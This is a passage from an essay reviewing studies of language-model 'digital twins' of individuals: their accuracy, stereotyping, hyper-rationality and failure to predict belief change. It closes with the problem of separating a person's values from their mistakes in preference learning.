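Peng and colleagues invited people from Twin-2K-500 back to answer questions unlike those in the original survey, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with those of an AI twin given that person's earlier answers. Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

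The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629, so most of the apparent accuracy comes from the way the measure works.

Here the additional data did help tell people apart. The average correlation across people was 0.20 for the full twins, against 0.145 for demographics alone. But a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04). Noise in the human answers can't explain a correlation this low. Even if people's answers to a question correlated at only 0.5 from one occasion to the next, a twin that perfectly captured the stable part would reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

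One of the five distortions Peng and colleagues describe is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On average, a full twin's answers differed by 0.175 of the scale from those of the model with no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of its human. Twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some of this is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about Ann should guess near the average. But the twin gives that guess as Ann's answer, without showing how uncertain it is.

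Stereotyping was another distortion. The full twins' answers were much closer to the demographic twins' answers than to those of the people themselves. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Their answers showed ideological biases too, expressing more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the people's own answers did.

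### Twins that know and reason too well

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, matters most for extrapolation because it can be mistaken for success. In the mega-study, twins tended to show perfect knowledge where the people they modelled did not, and to give the answers a better reasoner would give.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes several tasks in which twins based on Twin-2K-500 answered very differently from people. People who have just seen an arbitrary number tend to be drawn towards it when they estimate something, such as how many countries there are in Africa. Twins running on one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another task, betting on the more likely outcome every time wins most often. Every model did this, compared with 30% of people. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people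 typically refuse it, because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than cause a smaller harm by acting. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, depending on the model.

Twins on DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample, while twins on Gemma-4-31B reproduced only five. But a twin can reproduce a human bias without having modelled the person. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly favoured the default option in a well-known experiment, as people do, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same effect. The twins may have been following published results in the model's training data.

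The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant may be partly responsible. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this training, using records of more than 200,000 people in psychological experiments. In almost every comparison, the trained assistants were worse at predicting what people did. The effect was small on average, but larger in newer versions of Qwen and among the largest in experiments on reasoning. The researchers suggest that the original models pick up human shortcuts from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

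Suppose Fred's twin unintentionally includes the information that the diamond is in box B. If we ask which box Fred will request, the answer will be B. That happens to be his volition, but it is the wrong prediction, because Fred would ask for box A. We also can't use the twin to compare Fred before and after he learns where the diamond is, because it had that information from the start.

The extra rationality may also remove things that were not mistakes. One person might refuse the vaccine because she misjudged the risks, while another might refuse because she believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If both of their twins accept the vaccine, the second twin lacks a moral conviction that the real person holds.

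### Why do the two studies look so different?

The correlations in the 2024 version of the interview study were much higher than those Peng and colleagues found, partly because of how they were measured. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study's correlations were across many questions for one person, while theirs were across many people for one question, which is a harder test. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that children need love than that theft is fine, so a twin that always gave the national average would predict quite well which statements Ann agrees with more. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations within a person were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

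The 2026 personality results show the same problem. Predictions from twins given only demographics correlated at 0.73 with people's trait scores, but their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample mean for everyone. The combined twins did better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.86 and an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.65.

The difference in models probably explains less. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. These models are all older than Claude Opus 5.5, so today's models might do somewhat better on the same questions.

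I think the novelty of the questions matters most. A twin that has Ann's other GSS answers can draw on what she said about closely related matters, whereas the mega-study asked about new situations. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) measured correlation across people, as the mega-study did, but took its test questions from the same German household survey as the data in the twins' prompts. Its best correlation was 0.590, about three times the mega-study's average, even though it used open models that anyone can download. Zhang and Ma likewise found that a selection of relevant answers predicted personality almost as well as all the available data.

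Estimating a person's extrapolated volition means predicting their answers to questions even less like the ones they have already answered. Ann has never answered a survey after a year of reflecting on what she wants, and her present answers may be only loosely related to those she would give then.

### The individual or the average?

If we shuffled digital twins' answers to a question at random among the twins, the average and range of opinion would stay the same, but the answers would no longer tell us anything about a particular person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* and test how far existing twins have this problem by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies using Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more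 personal data improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers would need to ask.

A twin's accuracy also depends on the data it is given. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models did worse for people with very high or very low scores on a trait. When given a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 could produce fitting answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty seems to have been inferring the traits from the posts. GPT-4 and the other models in this study are old, but the results are still a reason for caution about building a twin from whatever a person has left online.

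The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues also tested whether personal information helps predict an individual's choices in experiments. Adding details such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores made almost no difference. This agrees with the weak results for demographics on the GSS, but it doesn't show that a two-hour interview would help as little.

Even a twin that predicts Ann well may respond inaccurately when we change something about her. Zhang and Ma explain that telling a model someone is 65 may also change what it infers about their health, income and retirement status. In Pearl's terms, we want the effect of do(age = 65), but the model may give us what is typical of 65-year-olds. If we tell Ann's twin that she has read that a food is healthy, it may infer that she is the kind of person who reads about nutrition.

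Twins may also react too strongly. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues included, the twins' combined responses exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, although they predicted well which effects would be larger.

### Centaur: a model trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model directly on human behaviour, instead of prompting an assistant to act like a person. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, which was made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment from the instructions and what the person has done so far.

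The researchers tested Centaur on people who were not in the training data. Their score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), against 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It also did better than Llama on experiments it had not seen, including logical reasoning problems and a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

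Critics of Centaur doubt that it predicts people for the right reasons. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all of them. It did so even when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. On two tasks, it beat those models when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns and does not really understand the tasks.

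The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the record showed participants ignoring it, and a good predictor would expect them to keep ignoring it. Centaur also did significantly worse without the proper instructions, so it was using them to some extent. But the other results show that a model can predict someone's next choice well without knowing what they are trying to do.

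Centaur ordinarily sees each of a person's real choices before predicting the next, so it can stay accurate by predicting that people will repeat themselves. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) instead showed it only its own earlier choices. In one task, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds are reversed after 50 rounds. People notice and switch, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first option to the end. The original Llama was worse at predicting people's choices in this task but behaved more like a person when it ran alone.

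The two teams partly disagree. In their 2025 study, Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own and reported that it scored about as well as people in a task that requires deciding how much to explore. Namazova and colleagues found that in the same task Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have separately found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from humans', according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

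Writing as a particular person is also harder than recognising what they wrote. In *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 picked a person's or character's real reply from four options 71.2% of the time. When it had to write the reply itself, it scored 48.5%, with GPT-5 also judging the match. A simulated year of thought would be entirely the model's own output, with no real answers from Ann along the way to correct it.

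Training a model on human choices in general has not yet produced better twins of particular people either. Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model trained this way, and these did worse than the twins built on GPT-4.1. Peng's team cautions that the cause may have been their question format or the older Llama model that Centaur is based on.

### Do the errors cancel across a population?

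Yudkowsky hoped that crude models could still place a whole population's agreement within a narrow range, such as 78% to 82%. This works only for errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each twin's error consists of a bias *b* that all twins share and an independent part with variance σ². For the average of *N* twins, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/N.

With a million twins the second term almost disappears, but the first stays exactly as it was.

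The mega-study shows that the shared part is large. The twins' average answer differed significantly from their humans' on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical difference was 0.352 standard deviations. If 80% of people agree with a statement, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the typical difference would be about 14 percentage points, while Yudkowsky's range allows for two points. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins are about as informative about an average as a sample of ten real people.

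Better twins reduce the problem. On the GSS, Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys together cut the average bias from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. In the same example, 0.16 would still be an error of about six points. Some of the biases also concern questions about AI that one might want to put to humanity. If all the twins are too willing to accept hiring by algorithm, adding more twins won't correct the error.

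Researchers can reduce a bias the twins share by asking some real people the same question and adjusting the twins' average to fit their answers. Wang and colleagues found that this can help, although small samples often gave no stable gain in precision. The method is practical for present opinions, but it can't correct an extrapolated average of what people would think after fifty more years of growing up, because no one can survey people who have already had those years.

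## Can a model predict what someone would think after learning more?

To extrapolate Ann's volition, we have to predict what she would say if she knew more. We usually can't check this prediction, because she doesn't have the extra knowledge yet. But researchers sometimes give people information and ask them the same questions before and after. We can then compare a model's predicted change of view with the real one.

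### Borrowing the answers of informed people

Political scientists were estimating informed opinion long before language models existed. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from six US presidential elections to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed. Roughly, he predicted each person's informed vote from the votes of well-informed people with the same social and demographic characteristics. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998).

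Bartels found that people's actual chance of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than the method predicts they would have with informed voters.

The method assumes that Ann, once informed, would answer like informed people who resemble her. Suppose 60% of well-informed people of her age, sex, education and income support a carbon tax, but only 40% of badly informed ones do. The method then gives an informed Ann a 60% chance of supporting it. In Pearl's notation, it uses

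P(supports | informed, traits) in place of P(supports | do(informed), traits).

The views of informed people with Ann's traits match what she would think after learning more only if informed and uninformed people with those traits don't differ in any other way that affects their view. They may differ. Some people read about the climate because they already worry about it, and the same reading might leave Ann unmoved.

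The method also predicts the same informed opinion for everyone with the same traits, whatever their reasons for their present view. And it can't predict what people would think if they knew more than the best-informed people in the survey, who know far less than Yudkowsky's AI could tell them.

### America in One Room

A deliberative poll is the nearest real test of "knew more". The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, bring them together to discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. But because the participants talk to each other, the poll also partly tests "had grown up farther together".

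*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five language models using one of these polls, America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered US voters in 2019. The researchers wrote a persona for each voter from 13 facts, such as party, age, income and marital status. Each model answered questions as that persona on a scale from 0 to 10, first without the briefing materials and then with them. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions, and the other models answered 20.

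The clearest failures were on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they are "not thinking clearly". The real participants' average hostility score fell by 0.21, but the score for GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50. Scores for the Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B personas fell, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants' score. The score for DeepSeek V3's personas barely changed, at +0.02.

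The size of the overshoot is partly an artefact of the scoring. One of the five statements says that the other side has good reasons for its views. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01, but the average counts this as an increase in hostility. If that statement is reverse-scored, human hostility fell by 0.62, and Gemini's overshoot shrinks from about 6.5 times the human change to about twice. The figures for Claude and Llama would presumably shrink too, but GPT-5.1 still predicts a change in the wrong direction.

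The table gives both versions of the average. Its last column shows the distance from people's average answers after the poll, averaged over the five questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results for each question.

| | Change in hostility, as published | With the favourable question reversed | Distance from people's later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | −0.62 | 0 |
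| Forecast that nobody changes | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 personas | +0.50 | +0.53 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash personas | −1.36 | −1.31 | 1.43 |

GPT-5.1's personas changed in the wrong direction but still ended up closer to the people than Gemini's did, because the two models' personas started at different scores. On the statement that opponents "just don't know enough", GPT-5.1's personas rose by 1.28 to finish at 6.03, while the people hardly moved and finished at 5.96. The final scores were close even though GPT-5.1 predicted the change poorly.

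The most accurate forecast was that nobody would change their answers. It had an unfair advantage because it used people's real answers from before the poll, which the personas didn't have. But anyone predicting what a living person would think after learning more can ask what they think now, so a useful model should beat this forecast.

Group averages also hide most of the change in individuals. A typical participant's answer to one of these questions moved by 2.09 points. The published average change was about a tenth of that, because some people became more hostile and others less. Some of the individual movement is ordinary inconsistency in survey answers. Wali and Tayyab also compared each GPT-5.1 persona with the person it was modelled on, leaving out cases where either one's answer didn't change. On average, the persona moved in the opposite direction 52.6% of the time, so it predicted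 the direction of one person's change about as well as a coin toss.

### Did the personas learn from the briefing?

Wali and Tayyab attribute this to what they call "self-sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear. In self-sycophancy, the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information it has just received. For example, if Ann is a Republican, a briefing on immigration might make her persona answer more like a stereotypical Republican, rather than as Ann would if she knew more about immigration.

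The results for GPT-5.1 fit this fairly well. Its personas moved the opposite way from people on four of the five questions about opponents, but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions. When the researchers named the party in the question, hostility rose by 0.24 towards the opposing party and fell by 1.09 towards the persona's own.

Gemini's scores did the reverse, falling by 0.34 for the opposing party and rising by 0.42 for its own. Higher scores on this scale mostly mean harsher judgements, so the rise looks more like the opposite of favouritism, although the paper treats the pattern as a stereotype of favouring one's own party. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is retrieving a stereotype or has learned some other association with the same effect.

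In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, since the reversal disappears without it.

The control also shows that reading about pasta made the personas friendlier to their political opponents, by more than the whole event did for the real participants. So part of the change after the real briefing may have had nothing to do with its content. Subtracting the effect of the irrelevant articles leaves a change of −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1. Gemini's response to the information itself may therefore have been much closer to the human response than the headline result suggests, and GPT-5.1's even further from it. Tests that add a true belief to a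 twin should also include a control that adds something irrelevant, so that this effect can be measured.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues built 498 AI agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of starting opinions, sex and age. They gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the person it was based on.

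The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds and gave a final answer. In a control condition, each agent went through the same rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. The table shows the percentage of agents that wanted to resume construction, among those that chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After the same rounds alone |
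|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | no such test |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The information made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models. Qwen's agents came within about two points of the panel after reading the summaries, but only because their support started far too high and then fell by 28 points. After the debate, most agents in all six models opposed resuming. A forecast that the panel would stay at 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the closest model missed it by about ten.

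When the researchers asked the six models directly, without a persona, all of them correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so missing information about the outcome doesn't explain the errors. Having that information doesn't explain them either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

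Debating made surprisingly little difference. In every model, the final result for agents who didn't debate was within nine points of the result for those who did. With GPT-6-sol, 14% of agents who debated changed their answer between reading the summaries and the end of the debate, compared with 12% of agents who reconsidered alone. Across the six models, these shares ranged from 14% to 35% with debate and from 12% to 35% without it.

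Some of these changes may be noise. In the researchers' separate experiments on other policy questions, GPT-6-sol's agents changed 16% of their answers when asked again without any discussion. So if Ann's twin changes its answer after a simulated conversation, we can't assume the conversation caused the change.

The real panel changed more than the table shows. The share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so about a third of the panel formed a view, even though the balance between the two sides hardly moved. When the researchers let the agents answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% at the end.

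Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent which side its real person had favoured at the start. This brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mainly because the agents stuck to the side they had been given, in effect predicting that people would not change their minds. Where that side differed from the agent's own answer after reading the summaries, the agent ended up on the given side at least 88% of the time.

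The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because each side's summary was only about 340 Korean characters long, whereas the real participants received study materials and spent three days with experts and moderators. A better simulation of the event might produce better predictions, but these would still be difficult to test on individuals because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

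### Which arguments change a person's mind?

Reddit's ChangeMyView forum makes it possible to test predictions about individuals. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers asked eight models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their mind.

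They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so guessing would be right half the time. In this case

κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5.

Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The best model was therefore right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%. The models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with the posters, so a vote among them would probably not help much.

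Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. The correct figure was 50% in both cases. A twin of Ann might likewise be easy or hard to persuade depending on how we phrase the request.

The models also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more likely to award a delta to replies with new material. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of people, but the models accepted only 24% of these replies on average. Such replies made up just 1% of the sample, so this difference is less certain.

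The task was difficult because the models knew nothing about the poster except the post, and the study doesn't show how well a human stranger would have done. Changing someone's mind also differs from informing them, since a persuasive reply can be wrong.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the models more information. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models tried to predict each person's second answer from the comments and the person's first answer, demographics and personality traits.

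When given a participant's real first answer, five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction. The typical error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. But participants often didn't change their answer, so here too a forecast of no change would probably be hard to beat. The models changed their answers more often than participants did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

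When the models had to guess the first answer as well, all six produced second answers that differed systematically from people's. Demographics and personality didn't make up for the missing answer. Pohl and colleagues warn that this could cause "simulation drift" over many rounds. If we extrapolate Ann through a hundred conversations, only the first starts from her real opinion, and each later one starts from the model's previous prediction.

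Berjawi (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, which used language models to simulate real Twitter users discussing COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. The simulations predicted individual opinions with less than half the error of the best classical model of how opinions spread. So language models can improve on simple formulas, though these users were reacting to social media rather than to balanced information.

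An explicit record of what a person believes may help too. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person with a network of related beliefs, each with a probability. Every argument raises or lowers some of those probabilities, and a language model turns the result into a reply. A language model judge gave these simulations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary prompted model. That score doesn't measure how well a simulation matches a particular person. Still, this is a psychological model in the sense used earlier, because it contains a belief that we could change, and its design may suit extrapolation better than a prompt does.

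### Who is doing the thinking?

In Yudkowsky's formula, "thought faster" includes thinking for longer. A language model can spend more computation on a question, usually by writing out its reasoning before it answers, but the extra reasoning may be the model's own rather than a continuation of Fred's.

In the banana example, a model playing Fred might find the simpler plan in seconds, or a better one that Fred would never have thought of. No setting on the model corresponds to a week of Fred's thought. More computation may let the model use more knowledge and skill that Fred lacks, which would worsen the hyper-rationality already seen in digital twins.

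Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found a possible example in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They built simple twins of 341 people and asked the twins how strongly they believed various political statements, on a scale from 0 to 4. The people averaged 2.25, models that answer directly averaged 2.55, and models that reason first averaged 1.45. Two thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models may have scored lower because they were better at noticing this. If so, reasoning made their answers more factually accurate but less like the people's own. This isn't a clean test of reasoning, because the two groups were different models rather than the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

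Reasoning can also help. When Wali and Tayyab had Gemini reason before answering, its personas no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the questions about opponents, but they still moved much too far.

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 18% switched sides when the argument came from another participant, 34% when it came from an expert, and 75% when it had no label. When it was labelled as the agent's own argument from its last turn, 93% switched. The agents may just have been trying to stay consistent. But if a model wrongly attributes a view to Ann on the first day of a long reflection, it may treat that view as hers from then on.

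A language model's own opinions can also change as it reads. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuasion consisted of relevant facts. If Ann's twin changes its answer after reading relevant facts, the change may reflect a shift in the model's opinions rather than how Ann's would change. One check would be to give the model the same facts without a persona and see whether its answer changes in the same way.

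Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer a mathematical picture of this problem. They had three copies of a model discuss medical diagnoses for five rounds. Sometimes the group became more confident in the correct answer than any of its members had been at the start, which couldn't happen if they were only averaging one another's opinions. Pokharel and Dantu proposed that a hidden "anchor", a belief of the model's own, was pulling each copy towards it. With no disagreement between the copies, the opinion *x* would change in each round according to

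x_new = x + β(b − x),

where *b* is the anchor and β is the strength of the pull. After *n* rounds, the remaining distance to the anchor is (1 − β)^n of what it was. For Llama 3.1 70B, β averaged 0.34, so after five rounds only 0.66^5, or about 13%, of the distance would remain.

If a twin behaved like this, *x* would start as Ann's opinion and end close to the model's. It would also settle down, which could easily look like Ann reaching a considered conclusion, so a stable answer after long thought is not enough to show that the answer is Ann's. The evidence that a twin would behave this way is limited, because the anchor clearly improved predictions of new discussions for only one of the three models, and none of the models was playing a particular person.

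### Testing a richer twin

Most of these experiments used personas based on only a few facts, such as five about a Korean voter or 13 about an American one. Those facts don't show why the person holds an opinion, and the reason often determines how they would respond to new information, as it did with the food Ann refused. A two-hour interview might reveal the reason, so interview twins could do much better than the personas in these studies.

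I have found no study that gives new information to a twin built from detailed data about a person, then compares the twin's answer with that person's later, better-informed view. The closest evidence is mixed. Pohl and colleagues showed that knowing a person's present opinion helps prediction a great deal. But the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys still exaggerated the effects of experiments, so more data about a person may not correct this error.

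Newer models might also do better, since the ones in the America in One Room study were well behind the best available by late 2026. However, GPT-6-sol is much newer than GPT-4.1-mini, and its agents finished further from the Shin-Kori panel than GPT-4.1-mini's did, although the researchers had switched off GPT-6-sol's reasoning.

A better test would be fairly straightforward. Researchers could interview the participants in a deliberative poll beforehand, build a twin of each one, and give the twin the same materials. They could then score it against the forecast that the person's answers won't change:

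skill = 1 − (twin's error / error of the no-change forecast).

A twin with perfect predictions would score 1, and one that did only as well as assuming no change would score 0. GPT-5.1's group averages on the five questions about opponents score about −0.9. The researchers should also survey some people twice without giving them new information in between, to find out how much answers vary, and give some twins irrelevant material.

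Such a test would cover only a few days of learning. In the conversations Moore and colleagues recorded, about half of the people hardly changed their views, while the rest tended to shift early and then partly drift back, so their answers depended on when they were asked, even within a few minutes. Researchers could survey the participants again after five years, but by then they would have changed jobs, had children or lost parents, and it would be hard to say how much of any change in their views came from what they had learned.

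## Can a model separate a person's values from their mistakes?

Suppose a twin passed that test so well that it correctly predicted what Fred would do and say in every possible situation. Its predictions would include his mistakes, but nothing in them would mark those as mistakes. Before anyone can make the modelled Fred think better, they have to decide which of his habits are errors and which express what he cares about.

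The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let an AI imitate that person. To choose better than the person, by the person's own standards, the AI also needs a model of their errors, which determines what parts of their behaviour it discards. We can't find that model of errors by looking for the most accurate predictions, because the person behaves the same way whatever we call an error.

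### Four explanations of one person

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) expresses this problem mathematically. The policy, π, is what a person does in each situation. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much they want each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward into the policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. So p(R) = π, and we want to know R but can observe only π.

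Suppose Fred drinks coffee instead of tea every morning and watches television instead of running every evening. Each pair of planner and reward in this table produces exactly that policy.

| | Planner | Rewards | What an AI serving those rewards would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Fred | picks the highest reward | coffee 1, tea 0; television 1, run 0 | coffee and television |
| Anti-rational Fred | picks the lowest reward | coffee −1, tea 0; television −1, run 0 | tea and a run |
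| Indifferent Fred | does the same whatever the rewards | all 0 | nothing in particular |
| Tired Fred | picks the highest reward in the morning and the least effort in the evening | coffee 1, tea 0; television 0, run 1 | coffee and a run |

Most people would find tired Fred the most plausible, especially if Fred says every night that he wishes he had gone for a run. But saying so is also behaviour, and the other accounts of Fred can explain it too. Rational Fred might get a further reward from saying it, and indifferent Fred says it because that is what he does. To count Fred's words as evidence of what he wants, we have to assume that he is usually right and truthful about his wants, which is an assumption about his planner.

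Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. So however much of a person's behaviour we observe, it can't by itself rule out any reward function.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because doubling all of Fred's rewards or adding ten to each doesn't change what he prefers. If we knew that he always chose perfectly, we could learn more by watching him in new situations, much as offering Ann a different food could reveal why she refused the old one. Without knowing that, new situations don't help, because we can extend each of the four explanations to fit whatever Fred does in them.

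*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by Armstrong, notes that if two physical theories make the same predictions in every case, either can be used to make predictions. In science, the choice between them might therefore not matter. The rational and anti-rational models of Fred also make the same predictions, but an AI trying to help him has to choose between coffee and tea.

An AI that brings the wrong drink loses the one point at stake. If it tosses a coin to choose, it loses half a point on average, whichever explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result that, whatever an AI does, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes planning for the worst case among all the reward functions that fit the data. This is sensible when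 those functions are fairly similar, but gives little guidance when they include exact opposites.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of the problem Ann's refusals illustrated. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's life but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on what is possible could distinguish the two worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder because their policy already includes how Fred would answer every question and react to every intervention, which leaves only the justified limits.

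### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the anti-rational and indifferent Freds by preferring simpler explanations, even though both Freds seem contrived.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Start with the shortest planner and reward pair that fits Fred. Applying the planner to the reward gives his policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. A few more short instructions turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent Fred. To get rational Fred, for example, we give a reward of 1 to whatever Fred does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. So for each of these three "degenerate" pairs,

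K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c,

where c is small in any programming language that can express those instructions briefly. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward is just as cheap. Every pair, including the one we would consider reasonable, therefore has a counterpart of about the same length with exactly the opposite reward.

This is true even if Fred's brain really contains a planner and a reward. The shortest description of his behaviour might then include them, but a degenerate pair could use the same description and add a line or two, so the reasonable pair is at best about as simple as the degenerate one.

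Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that a reasonable pair does worse than tie. It has to specify how biased Fred is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, a bias called anchoring. A reasonable pair would have to include the exact size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle many questions about what counts as a mistake, which Fred's behaviour leaves open.

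Suppose a degenerate pair takes 100 bits more to describe than Fred's policy, and the reasonable pair takes 10,000 bits more. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so it would make the reasonable pair 2^9,900 times less likely than the degenerate one. These figures are invented, but any large gap would also make the reasonable pair far less likely. We could avoid this by designing a programming language in which the reasonable pair has a very short name, but we would need to know the pair first.

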